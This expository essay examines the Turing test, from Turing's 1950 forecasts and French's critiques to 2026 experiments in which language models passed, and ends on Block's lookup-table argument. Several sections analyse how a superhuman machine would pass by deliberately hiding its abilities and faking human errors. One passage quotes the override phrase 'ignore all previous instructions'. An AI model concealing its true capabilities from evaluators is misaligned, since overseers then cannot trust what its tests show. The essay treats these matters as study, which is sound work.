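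Two years later Turing changed some of the test's rules in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). A jury replaced the single interrogator. Each jury had to judge many times, and sometimes the witness was a man. To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing gave no figure.

### The forecast for the year 2000

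In the 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. Many people have since treated this prediction as a pass mark, which a machine meets if it fools 30 percent of its interrogators.

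However, Turing's 30 percent figure was only a forecast of how well machines would do by a certain date. As Copeland points out, the standard for success comes from the original game between a man and a woman. A machine that fools the interrogator in 30 percent of games is worse at it than the men if they succeed in 45 percent of theirs, but better if they succeed in only 20 percent.

The radio discussion also counts against a 30 percent pass mark. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing expected it to be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Unless he had become much more pessimistic in the two years after making his forecast for 2000, he didn't think a machine that met it would have passed.

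### A machine that thinks differently

Turing himself raised the main objection to his test. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but we wouldn't conclude that he can't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what people do, and it would fail the test because of that difference.

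Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that the objection wouldn't matter if somebody could build a machine that played the game well anyway. In other words, passing would be enough to show that a machine thinks, but failing wouldn't show that it doesn't. Copeland compares this to breathing, since someone who breathes unaided is alive, but someone who doesn't may be alive too. Whether passing is enough is a separate dispute, which involves machines that look up ready-made answers or follow rules without understanding them.

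Turing's reply works well if the goal is to build machines that reach human level, because the ones that do will pass. It is less helpful for a superintelligence. The further a machine's thinking exceeds ours, the more likely it is to fail unless it pretends to think at our level, and we can learn nothing about its intelligence from that failure.

Turing expected a machine that is better than people to hide its advantage. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* argues that a mathematician as brilliant as Turing probably didn't leave the mistake there by accident. It is also a very human mistake, since someone who forgot to carry a one into the hundreds column would get the same answer. The witness then takes 15 seconds to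 correctly find a checkmate in one move.

Later in the paper, Turing considers the claim that an interrogator could always unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replies that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, chosen to confuse the interrogator. A mechanical fault would probably show up as a poor choice of mistake. For example, a wrong first digit would look stranger than a forgotten carry.

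A machine doesn't need a human-like mind to imitate a person. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough memory and speed could imitate any machine that works in distinct steps, and no interrogator could tell the two apart. He thought a computer could also imitate a brain closely enough for the imitation game, although a brain doesn't work in distinct steps. Extra speed helps, because a fast machine can work out what a person would say and then wait before answering.

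### Questions that draw on a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that the test was almost useless for detecting intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Stones and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because the test only detects flight that resembles a local seagull's.

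French argued that the Turing test detects only human intelligence, and only that of people from one culture. He supported this with questions he called "subcognitive", because their answers depend on associations that people aren't aware of. For instance, people recognise "butter" as a word sooner after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure such differences in a group of people the day before the test and then see which witness has a similar pattern.

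Other questions look more ordinary, such as how good "Flugly" is as a name for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. Most people find such questions easy, but few could explain their answers. French thought a machine could answer them like a person only if it had lived as we do. He also argued that the test can detect differences in the body, a claim central to his argument in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000). Someone with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors, and the right questions would reveal this.

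Forbidding these questions wouldn't help, because nobody can separate them from the rest. In another of Turing's sample conversations, the interrogator asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a Shakespeare sonnet. The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The question is about poetry, but the answer depends on how people feel about winter.

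Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program without a body could find such associations in text. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. A word beginning with "Flu" appeared near "bear" on 421 of the 508,833 pages that mentioned both "bear" and "teddy". For "actress" and "glamorous", it was one page out of 12,216. When he converted the results to a scale from 1 to 10, "Flugly" scored 10 as a name for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 1 for a film star, the order French had expected.

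This was weak evidence, since the film star's score depended on a single page. French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, noted that "Fluviana", a plausible name for an actress, would have got the same score as "Flugly". They also tried Turney's program on new questions. Of twenty names, it rated "John" the best for both a father and a mother. It also rated lawyers as slightly more like kangaroos than like "slimeballs", while 26 undergraduates disagreed.

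One argument that an interrogator can identify the machine applies to any program. Before the test, the interrogator can try out many questions on people and on the machine, and keep only those that they answer differently. Even a machine that gives human answers to most questions can be identified this way if it answers a few differently from people.

French later became less certain that machines would need to live like people. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (French, 2012), he asked readers to put their palms together, fold down their middle fingers and try to separate each of the other pairs of fingertips. The ring fingers won't part. A computer can't try this, but he accepted that it could learn the answer from somebody who had. He thought that with enough recordings of people's lives, a machine might build a network of associations similar enough to ours to pass the test.

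French's claim that a machine has to live a human life to pass the test looks too strong now that we have language models. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, counts it as a scientific discovery that a machine can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. French is still right, and Turney agreed, that the test favours human intelligence, so even a wise alien would fail it.

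French's scoring rule also has a flaw that matters more for capable machines. He proposed picking as the human whichever witness gave answers closer to the survey averages. But individual people have some odd opinions, so a machine that knew the averages and gave them as its answers would score closer than nearly any real person. The interrogator would then pick the machine as the human almost every time, unless they noticed that its answers were suspiciously typical.

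### Normal intelligence

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that Turing wanted to test normal rather than exceptional intelligence. Normal people make mistakes, so a machine has to make them too. Kabbach's example is spelling. Hardly anyone spells perfectly, so a machine that always does is following an ideal that people only aim at. He calls this "artificial smartness" and thinks developers of systems such as ChatGPT are mostly trying to achieve it, because few customers want a machine that makes mistakes.

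Kabbach concludes that such models are unlikely to pass, though he accepts that developers could train them to make mistakes. That would take some research, because the models would have to make the same kinds of mistakes as people, about as often. His conclusion is about what developers want from their products, and it doesn't show that a very capable model couldn't pass. In the same year, Gonçalves assumed that machines could now pass.

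Kabbach also reads Turing's "average interrogator" as the combined judgement of many people rather than as one ordinary person. Each judge picks the witness who seems normal to them, and people differ about what is normal. The human witnesses also know that they are in a contest, so they may act the way they think a normal person should, and the machine then has to match that behavior.

Gonçalves defends the test differently, as a thought experiment. He points out that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never planned to run it, and that regular contests began only in the 1990s. Turing would have been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, but his critics dismissed chess as rule-following and regarded language as the mark of real thought. On this reading, Turing chose conversation to answer his critics by their own standard. Turing's paper gives some support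 to the thought-experiment view, since he wrote that he was asking whether "imaginable computers" could do well, not whether existing ones could. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his views would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

As a thought experiment, the Turing test is an argument that a computer could in principle do what a mind does. Machines that can do more than people don't weaken that argument, but they become a problem when people use the test to measure a particular machine.

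Gonçalves would make the test harder for such a machine by requiring that nobody engineered it specifically to pass, so its human failings must come from learning and not from trickery. Turing did write that a machine taught by experience would naturally pick up "human fallibility", and he called it cheating to arrange its education so that it developed into a form chosen in advance. But the condition is hard to reconcile with his machine that gets sums wrong on purpose, or with his remark on the radio that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks". Under the condition, a machine that only pretends to be fallible doesn't qualify, however convincing it is.

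### The best possible interrogator

A little probability theory shows exactly what the test can detect. Suppose the interrogator questions one witness, who is equally likely to be a person or a machine. For a given set of questions, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a human witness gives the answers *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the machine gives them. An interrogator who knew both probabilities would do best by guessing "human" if *P*(*x*) is larger and "machine" if *Q*(*x*) is larger. The probability of being right is then:

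½ Σ max(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Since the values of *P* add up to 1, and so do those of *Q*, this is the same as:

½ + ½ × TV, where TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine answers. It is 0 if the machine gives each answer exactly as often as people do, in which case even a perfect interrogator can only guess. It is 1 if the machine never gives an answer that a person would give, in which case a perfect interrogator is always right.

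The distance does not indicate whether the machine is better or worse than people. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time and the interrogator notes only whether each answer is right. A machine that is right 20 percent of the time is at a distance of 0.4 from people, so the best interrogator identifies it 70 percent of the time. A machine that is always right is also at a distance of 0.4, so the best interrogator identifies it just as often. A machine that matches the human rate of 60 percent is at a distance of 0, even if it could score higher.

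More questions make differences easier to detect. The table shows how often the best interrogator is right after one question and after five, assuming the answers are independent.

| Machine's share of correct answers | Interrogator right after one question | Interrogator right after five questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 83% |
| 40% | 60% | 68% |
| 60% (same as people) | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% |
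| 100% | 70% | 96% |

The perfect machine is now easier to identify than the one that gets only 20 percent of questions right. A person gets all five questions right only 7.8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), so a perfect score is strong evidence of a machine. The 20 percent machine's scores vary more, and some are typical of a person. The interrogator can do at least as well when a human witness is also present, as in Turing's first version, and the figures for the perfect machine stay the same.

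An interrogator can detect even a small difference by asking enough questions. Turing, who found the evidence for telepathy overwhelming, imagined a man who could name the suit of a hidden card 130 times in 400, when guessing would give about 100. With one card, the best interrogator would identify the witness only 54 percent of the time, but with 400 cards the rate would rise to about 95 percent.

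Real people's answers are correlated, because someone who knows one fact about a subject usually knows others. In the extreme case, 60 percent of people know all five answers and the rest know none. The perfect machine then looks like a well-informed person, and the best interrogator catches it only 70 percent of the time, however many such questions there are. A machine that randomly got each answer right with 60 percent probability would now be caught about 96 percent of the time, because it would usually mix right and wrong answers, which no person does. So besides matching people's average score on every question, the machine has to answer like one consistent person.

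Turing understood that the best answer in the game isn't always the most accurate one. He discussed a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact results. He wrote that a digital computer imitating one, when asked for π, should choose at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, with 3.14 coming up 55 percent of the time. The best interrogator would be right 72.5 percent of the time if the computer always answered 3.14, and every time if it gave π to ten decimal places.

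The formula gives the best result any interrogator could achieve. Real interrogators do worse because they don't know how people in general would answer, or how the machine would. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) describes a way to get closer to the limit. Researchers collected word associations from people and from several language models, and they both asked human judges to tell them apart and trained simple programs to do it. A program trained on many examples can detect differences in how often answers occur that a person would miss.

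A machine is more convincing than a real person if interrogators pick it as the human in more than half of the games. This happens only when they have a mistaken idea of what people are like, because the best interrogator never does worse than chance. A superhuman machine might exploit that idea very skilfully. Turing briefly considered that a machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but he thought it unlikely to make much difference.

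### Hiding an ability, revealing it or not trying

A superhuman machine can pass the Turing test by hiding its ability. To do this, it needs to know which questions people find hard, which mistakes they make and how long they take to answer, and it needs to play one consistent character. A pass is good evidence that the machine can do these things, but it shows only the minimum the machine is capable of. A chess grandmaster who convincingly imitates a beginner will get a beginner's rating. In the same way, the interrogator can't tell whether a machine that passes has more ability than it shows.

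The Turing test can't measure superhuman ability just by using harder questions. If no person could answer a question in the time available, a correct answer gives the machine away, so a machine designed to pass will hide its ability by saying that it doesn't know.

If a superhuman machine can't hide its ability, it will fail. A machine that had learned to reason without human examples, as AlphaZero learned chess, might not know which of its thoughts would seem strange to us. It would get the same verdict as a crude chatbot, because the verdict records only whether the interrogator could tell the machine from a person. French complained in 1990 that the test allows no degrees of intelligence, although dogs clearly have more than spiders and less than people. But anyone who reads the conversation can see whether the machine failed because it couldn't follow the questions or because it answered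 them too well.

A third possibility is that the machine doesn't try to pass as a person. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) describes a machine that tells the interrogator it is a computer, so there is no point asking what it feels like to fall off a bicycle, but offers to discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis. That admission would make it fail the test immediately. French thought machines like this were a better goal for AI, and he suggested as a challenge a program that could discover and prove theorems worth publishing for the mathematics alone. AI systems did that in 2026 without pretending to be human.

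The interrogator can already tell that such a machine is not a person, but can still question it and judge its answers. Turing noted that oral examinations already use the game in this form, with only one witness, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". A better answer earns a better mark in an oral examination, so superhuman ability is no longer a disadvantage, provided the examiner can tell that the answer is better.

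## Have machines passed the Turing test, and what did passing show?

Language models have passed the Turing test in its most familiar form, with one human witness, one machine and a five-minute limit. The best evidence is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), posted as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *PNAS* in May 2026. The models did best when they played someone who knew much less than they did. Their success is therefore good evidence that they can imitate people in a short chat, but almost no evidence of how far their abilities exceed ours.

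### Earlier attempts

The early programs that did best played characters who had an excuse for odd answers. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Kenneth Colby's PARRY, from the early 1970s, imitated a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who read its interviews could not reliably tell them from interviews with real patients. The businessman Hugh Loebner paid for a yearly contest from 1991, but no program ever won his prize for being indistinguishable from a person. *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* (Biever, 2023) reports that the contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 10 of 30 judges in London. The organisers declared that it had passed, treating Turing's 30 percent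 forecast as a pass mark. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted with a stranger for two minutes, and they recognised the AI systems only 60 percent of the time. In later experiments, interrogators who questioned a single witness per game judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of games and GPT-4o in 77 percent.

A machine can pass more easily when it is the only witness, because the interrogator can compare it only with a mental picture of a person and may be inclined to call everyone human. When a real person was also present, interrogators correctly identified earlier language models more than 90 percent of the time.

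### Three parties and five minutes

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was human and gave a reason. The machines' replies appeared after a delay based on message length, so speed wouldn't give them away. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

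The machine witnesses were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. All three models got a basic prompt containing an explanation that they were in a Turing test, instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, and some recent news. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also got the persona of a young introvert who knew about internet culture, used slang and did not know a great deal about the world. The table shows each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

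| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators don't pick the real person significantly more often than chance. Under this rule, any machine would pass if careless interrogators guessed at random, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 percent of games, so most of them were paying attention.

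The result for GPT-4.5 is stronger than the one for LLaMa. With its persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate significantly above 50 percent among both undergraduates and Prolific participants, whereas LLaMa's was significantly above 50 percent only among Prolific participants. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates. Allowing for chance, its true win rate with them could be from about 36 to 55 percent, so it may have been noticeably less convincing than a real student.

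GPT-4.5's win rate is also stranger, because it seems to have been more convincing than the people. Reversing every verdict in its games would have made 73 percent of them correct. The conversations must therefore have contained clues to which witness was the machine, and the interrogators responded to those clues but drew the wrong conclusion.

Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, a machine that does significantly better than people has failed a test of indistinguishability. But they point out that if two people competed as witnesses, one might win more often because of their personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. This is a fair defence of saying that GPT-4.5 passed. It also means, as they say, that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, which may not be how people really behave.

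### What the wins show about ability

The results suggest that the test did not measure ability, because more capable systems did not reliably win more often. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without the persona, but the persona doubled its win rate. GPT-4o, which could write essays and working computer code, did no better than ELIZA, which matches keywords to stock replies. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because its replies sounded sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

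Interrogators seldom asked questions that could have revealed superhuman ability. They made small talk in 61 percent of games, asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50 percent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants and asked more logic and mathematics questions. But they did better with almost every type of question, so their choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference.

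The reasons interrogators gave were mostly about style. In 27 percent of games they mentioned the witness's language, such as a typing mistake, and in 23 percent how the conversation flowed. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were less common but among the most accurate. One interrogator explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". These interrogators treated ignorance as evidence of being human, much as Turing expected when he imagined a machine that deliberately made arithmetic mistakes.

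The persona gave the models a reason to seem ignorant. The experiments can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the slang or shyness, but Bergen thinks humanlike mistakes mattered. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he says the models didn't win by displaying knowledge and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

A win rate of 73 percent might reflect a narrow superhuman ability to seem human to strangers in a five-minute chat, but the comparison wasn't quite fair to the people. Jones and Bergen chose the model's persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models, whereas the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. To show that the model is better than people at this, researchers would have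 to compare it with people skilled at playing a part, such as actors.

### Short games, untrained interrogators and prompts

Five minutes allows only a few questions, and the median conversation had eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to chat for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

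GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant. The median conversation now had 22 messages, and interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

The longer games still leave some doubt about the effect of time. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 percent, a drop that chance could explain. The gap between GPT-4.5's 76 percent in that group and GPT-5's 59 percent is too large to be explained by chance, but it could be due to the different model, the longer games, or the interrogators having had more time to get used to chatbots. Fifteen minutes is also short compared with a friendship or a working relationship, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying games that last for hours.

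Another objection is that the interrogators weren't experts. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. But interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Few tried either tactic, and those who did may already have been better at the game, so it is unclear whether people could learn to catch the models. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts, offering prizes and letting interrogators practise with feedback.

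The third common complaint is that the models needed so much help from their prompts. Jones and Bergen reply that ELIZA also depends on instructions that a person wrote, and that a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into a model so that it wouldn't need the prompt. But they concede it is significant that the models did not reliably pass with the basic prompt, which told them to seem human but not how. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

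Bergen's distinction matters for more capable machines because a superintelligence should be able to work out what people expect without being told. Passing with only the basic prompt would therefore be better evidence of general ability than passing with a detailed persona.

### Imitation in six tasks

A much larger study also tested imitation outside conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell the two apart. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, but its best-known manuscript is titled *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*.

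In most of the tests, a judge looked at a single answer or a finished conversation and couldn't ask questions. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The table shows how often human judges recognised human and machine answers, and the average of the two. The last column shows the same average for simple programs that the researchers trained on labelled examples.

| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average for human judges | Average for trained programs |
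|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | Much higher than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66%, from single sentences |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Lower than people |
| Listing objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

The human judges did only slightly better than chance on every task, and practice with feedback didn't improve their results significantly. But 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognising machine answers, though no better at recognising human ones. This is some evidence that expertise helps, contrary to what Jones and Bergen found, although reading finished answers is a different skill from questioning a witness.

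The trained programs did much better than people on most tasks, so a machine can fool people while differing measurably from them. Part of the programs' advantage came from seeing far more examples. When the researchers trained them on as few examples as the human judges had seen with feedback, people did better at captions and colours, and people and programs were about equal at conversation. The programs kept their lead on the other three tasks.

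An AI system without this sort of training can be a poor judge. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbot judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged conversations badly when given no examples, but did better than chance after seeing one conversation with the speakers correctly labelled.

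They also ran live games in which a judge questioned a person and a machine together. Judges identified GPT-3.5 every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. They made mistakes when the machine was a LLaMa-3 model without its usual safeguards, though they did better as the conversations got longer. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* suggests clues that judges could have used against GPT-3.5. The model sometimes admitted to being an AI when it refused a question. It could also discuss topics in physics and chemistry that most people find difficult, and doing so would have helped give it away.

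### Does better performance make a better imitator?

Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to imitate people correlated only minimally with standard measures of AI performance. Although the study was large, this is narrow evidence that the Turing test doesn't measure ability, because the comparison used only the captioning task and at most nine models.

For each model, the researchers compared how easily judges recognised its captions as machine-written with its scores on two standard measures, BLEU and CIDEr. BLEU checks how many short sequences of words in a caption also appear in captions that people wrote for the same image. CIDEr does much the same but gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole set of images. The results didn't match well. For example, the model GIT had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP was better at imitating people.

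Nine models are too few to show that two things are unrelated. With nine, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a fairly strong relationship could exist without reaching significance.

BLEU and CIDEr are also poor measures of ability above human level, because both reward a caption for resembling what people wrote. A caption that mentioned something important that every human writer had missed would probably get a low score on both. The comparison therefore covers only two kinds of likeness to people, sharing their words and convincing a judge. It shows that a machine can do well on one and not the other, but not what happens to imitation as a machine becomes more capable than people.

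The researchers' simplest argument, which doesn't depend on a correlation, is that imitating a person is different from being right. If a dog in a picture is mostly hidden, a person and a machine may both call it a wolf. Both are wrong, but the machine has imitated the person perfectly. A machine and a person can also both describe an image correctly while noticing different things, so being right doesn't guarantee a good imitation.

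### Would a harder test reveal superhuman ability?

Some researchers think we should stop measuring AI against people in this way. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article, published in *Science* in August, which argues that although the Turing test is no longer a formal benchmark, its focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people discuss AGI and superintelligence. Others have proposed harder versions of the test. Most would be better at catching a weak imitator but still couldn't measure a machine that is better than people.

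The best-known version with longer games comes from a 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil bet $20,000, to go to charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview four witnesses, a machine and three people, for two hours per witness, or 24 hours in total. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the witnesses from least to most human, and the machine's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

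The bet doesn't fall due until the end of 2029, and no machine is known to have taken the test under these rules. The wins in five-minute and 15-minute tests don't settle the bet, because in two hours a judge can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. But the test has only three judges. If a machine had only a 30 percent chance of fooling each judge independently, it would still fool at least two of them 22 percent of the time.

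Longer games require better imitation, but they still can't show whether a machine exceeds human intelligence. The best possible result is for all three judges to rank the machine as the most human witness, and a superintelligence could do no better. Expert judges wouldn't change this, because a machine built to win would still hide any knowledge that no person has.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a "total Turing test" around 1990. To pass, a robot would have to do everything a person can do, in the physical world as well as in conversation, and people would have to be unable to tell the difference for as long as a lifetime. This answers the complaint that the original test ignores seeing, moving and handling objects. It would also be far harder to pass, because the robot would have to match human weaknesses as well as skills, which would mean hiding abilities such as lifting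 a car or never dropping anything.

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) applies the same idea to animals. In its "embodied Turing test", an artificial beaver passes if its behaviour, including how it builds dams, is indistinguishable from a real beaver's. This test has a ceiling, because a machine that built much better dams than any beaver would fail.

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate experts, proposed a test without small talk in 2003. A machine competes with a member of the US National Academies in a field of science, engineering or medicine, and another member, acting as judge, questions both about problems in that field. The contest is held in three fields, and the machine succeeds if the judge in at least one can't reliably tell which contestant is the machine.

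This raises the human standard from an ordinary person to a leading expert and ensures that the questions are about ability. But the machine still succeeds by being indistinguishable from the expert, so it would lose if its answers were far better than any expert's. Asking the judge which witness gave the better answers, instead of which one is the machine, is a small change that would remove this problem. Like an oral examination, the test would then reward superhuman ability as long as the judge could tell a good answer from a better one.

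Djallel Bouneffouf, Matthew Riemer and Kush Varshney proposed the Shepherd Test in 2025. A tester would watch how a machine treats less intelligent agents and how it weighs their welfare against its own interests, rather than how well it imitates a person. The test is based on how people treat animals, which we care for, manipulate and use for our own purposes. The researchers argue that an AI crosses an important and possibly dangerous threshold when it can do all of this to less intelligent agents while also looking after its own survival.

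No human witness takes part, so a machine doesn't lose by being better than people. But the test is more about power and moral judgement than about how intelligent the machine is, and its result depends on who the weaker agents are. A shepherd passes with sheep. A machine that managed a group of simple programs would show that it was more capable than those programs, but it might still be far below us. It could show that it was above us only if the weaker agents were at least as capable as people. If they were people, the test would involve letting a machine manipulate them, so Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney suggest developing the test in simulated environments first.

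## Can behaviour alone show that something is intelligent?

Turing held that passing his test would be enough to show that a machine thinks. His critics answer that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the dispute by comparing intelligence to a cold on the critics' view and to fluency in Italian on Turing's. A boy can fake a cold, because the illness is an infection and the coughing is only a symptom. But nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking it well is all there is to fluency.

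### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that intelligence is more like the cold comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

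A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. In principle, a large and clever team could list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the team might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say at each point. The team then stores the list in a very simple machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

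This machine would pass any hour-long Turing test. It would also have a general capacity to reply sensibly, because its list covers everything the interrogator might have typed. But it only matches text against a list. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the people who wrote the replies. If he is right, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

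Block argued that a machine that had learned to solve problems would be using its own intelligence, just as children use their own even though their parents helped to produce it. This was his reply to the objection that no computer could be intelligent in its own right because people program them all. When the lookup machine makes a clever pun, however, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The copier's brilliant play isn't evidence of the copier's own intelligence.

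The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) doubted even the comparison with a toaster. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* supposes that researchers write a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules could then rewrite it, step by step, into faster programs that give the same replies, until only a table was left. McDermott argues that anyone who thinks the original program has mental states should say the table has them too. Block could answer that rewriting a program until no reasoning is left also removes the intelligence. Their disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on intuitions about a machine that nobody has seen.

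### The Chinese room

In Searle's Chinese room, a man follows written rules without understanding Chinese. Searle argued that no system that merely manipulates symbols understands anything. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. As Shieber points out, Block's claim is much weaker than Searle's. Block claims that a trivially simple symbol-manipulator could pass the test, but he accepts that some more complicated ones would be intelligent.

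The Chinese room argument is about whether a machine understands what it says. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so better answers wouldn't change his conclusion. If the room began to prove new theorems, he could still say that the man inside had no idea what they meant. The argument therefore has little bearing on whether a machine can do more than people. The worry about stored replies is more relevant, because a real machine that depended on them would fail once somebody asked it something new.

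### How large the table would be

Block's table would be too large to exist in our universe. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of likely texts. A conversation of 1,000 characters takes about a minute to speak and has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, likely versions. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing just one reply to each likely version of the interrogator's half, about 500 characters, would still require about 10¹⁵⁰ replies. For an hour-long test, Block considered a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

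The table would also have to store pauses. McDermott notes that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both questions equally fast would reveal that the machine was not human.

René Descartes made a similar argument in 1637. He thought that a machine would need a special arrangement of its parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice have enough of these arrangements to act in all the situations that people can handle by using reason (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, *Can Machines Philosophize?*, 2025).

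### From a sample of replies to a general ability

Shieber uses the size of the table to make a statistical argument for the Turing test. A tester sees only a sample of a machine's behaviour, and the argument's first step compares this sampling to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, at least half of the board is probably red.

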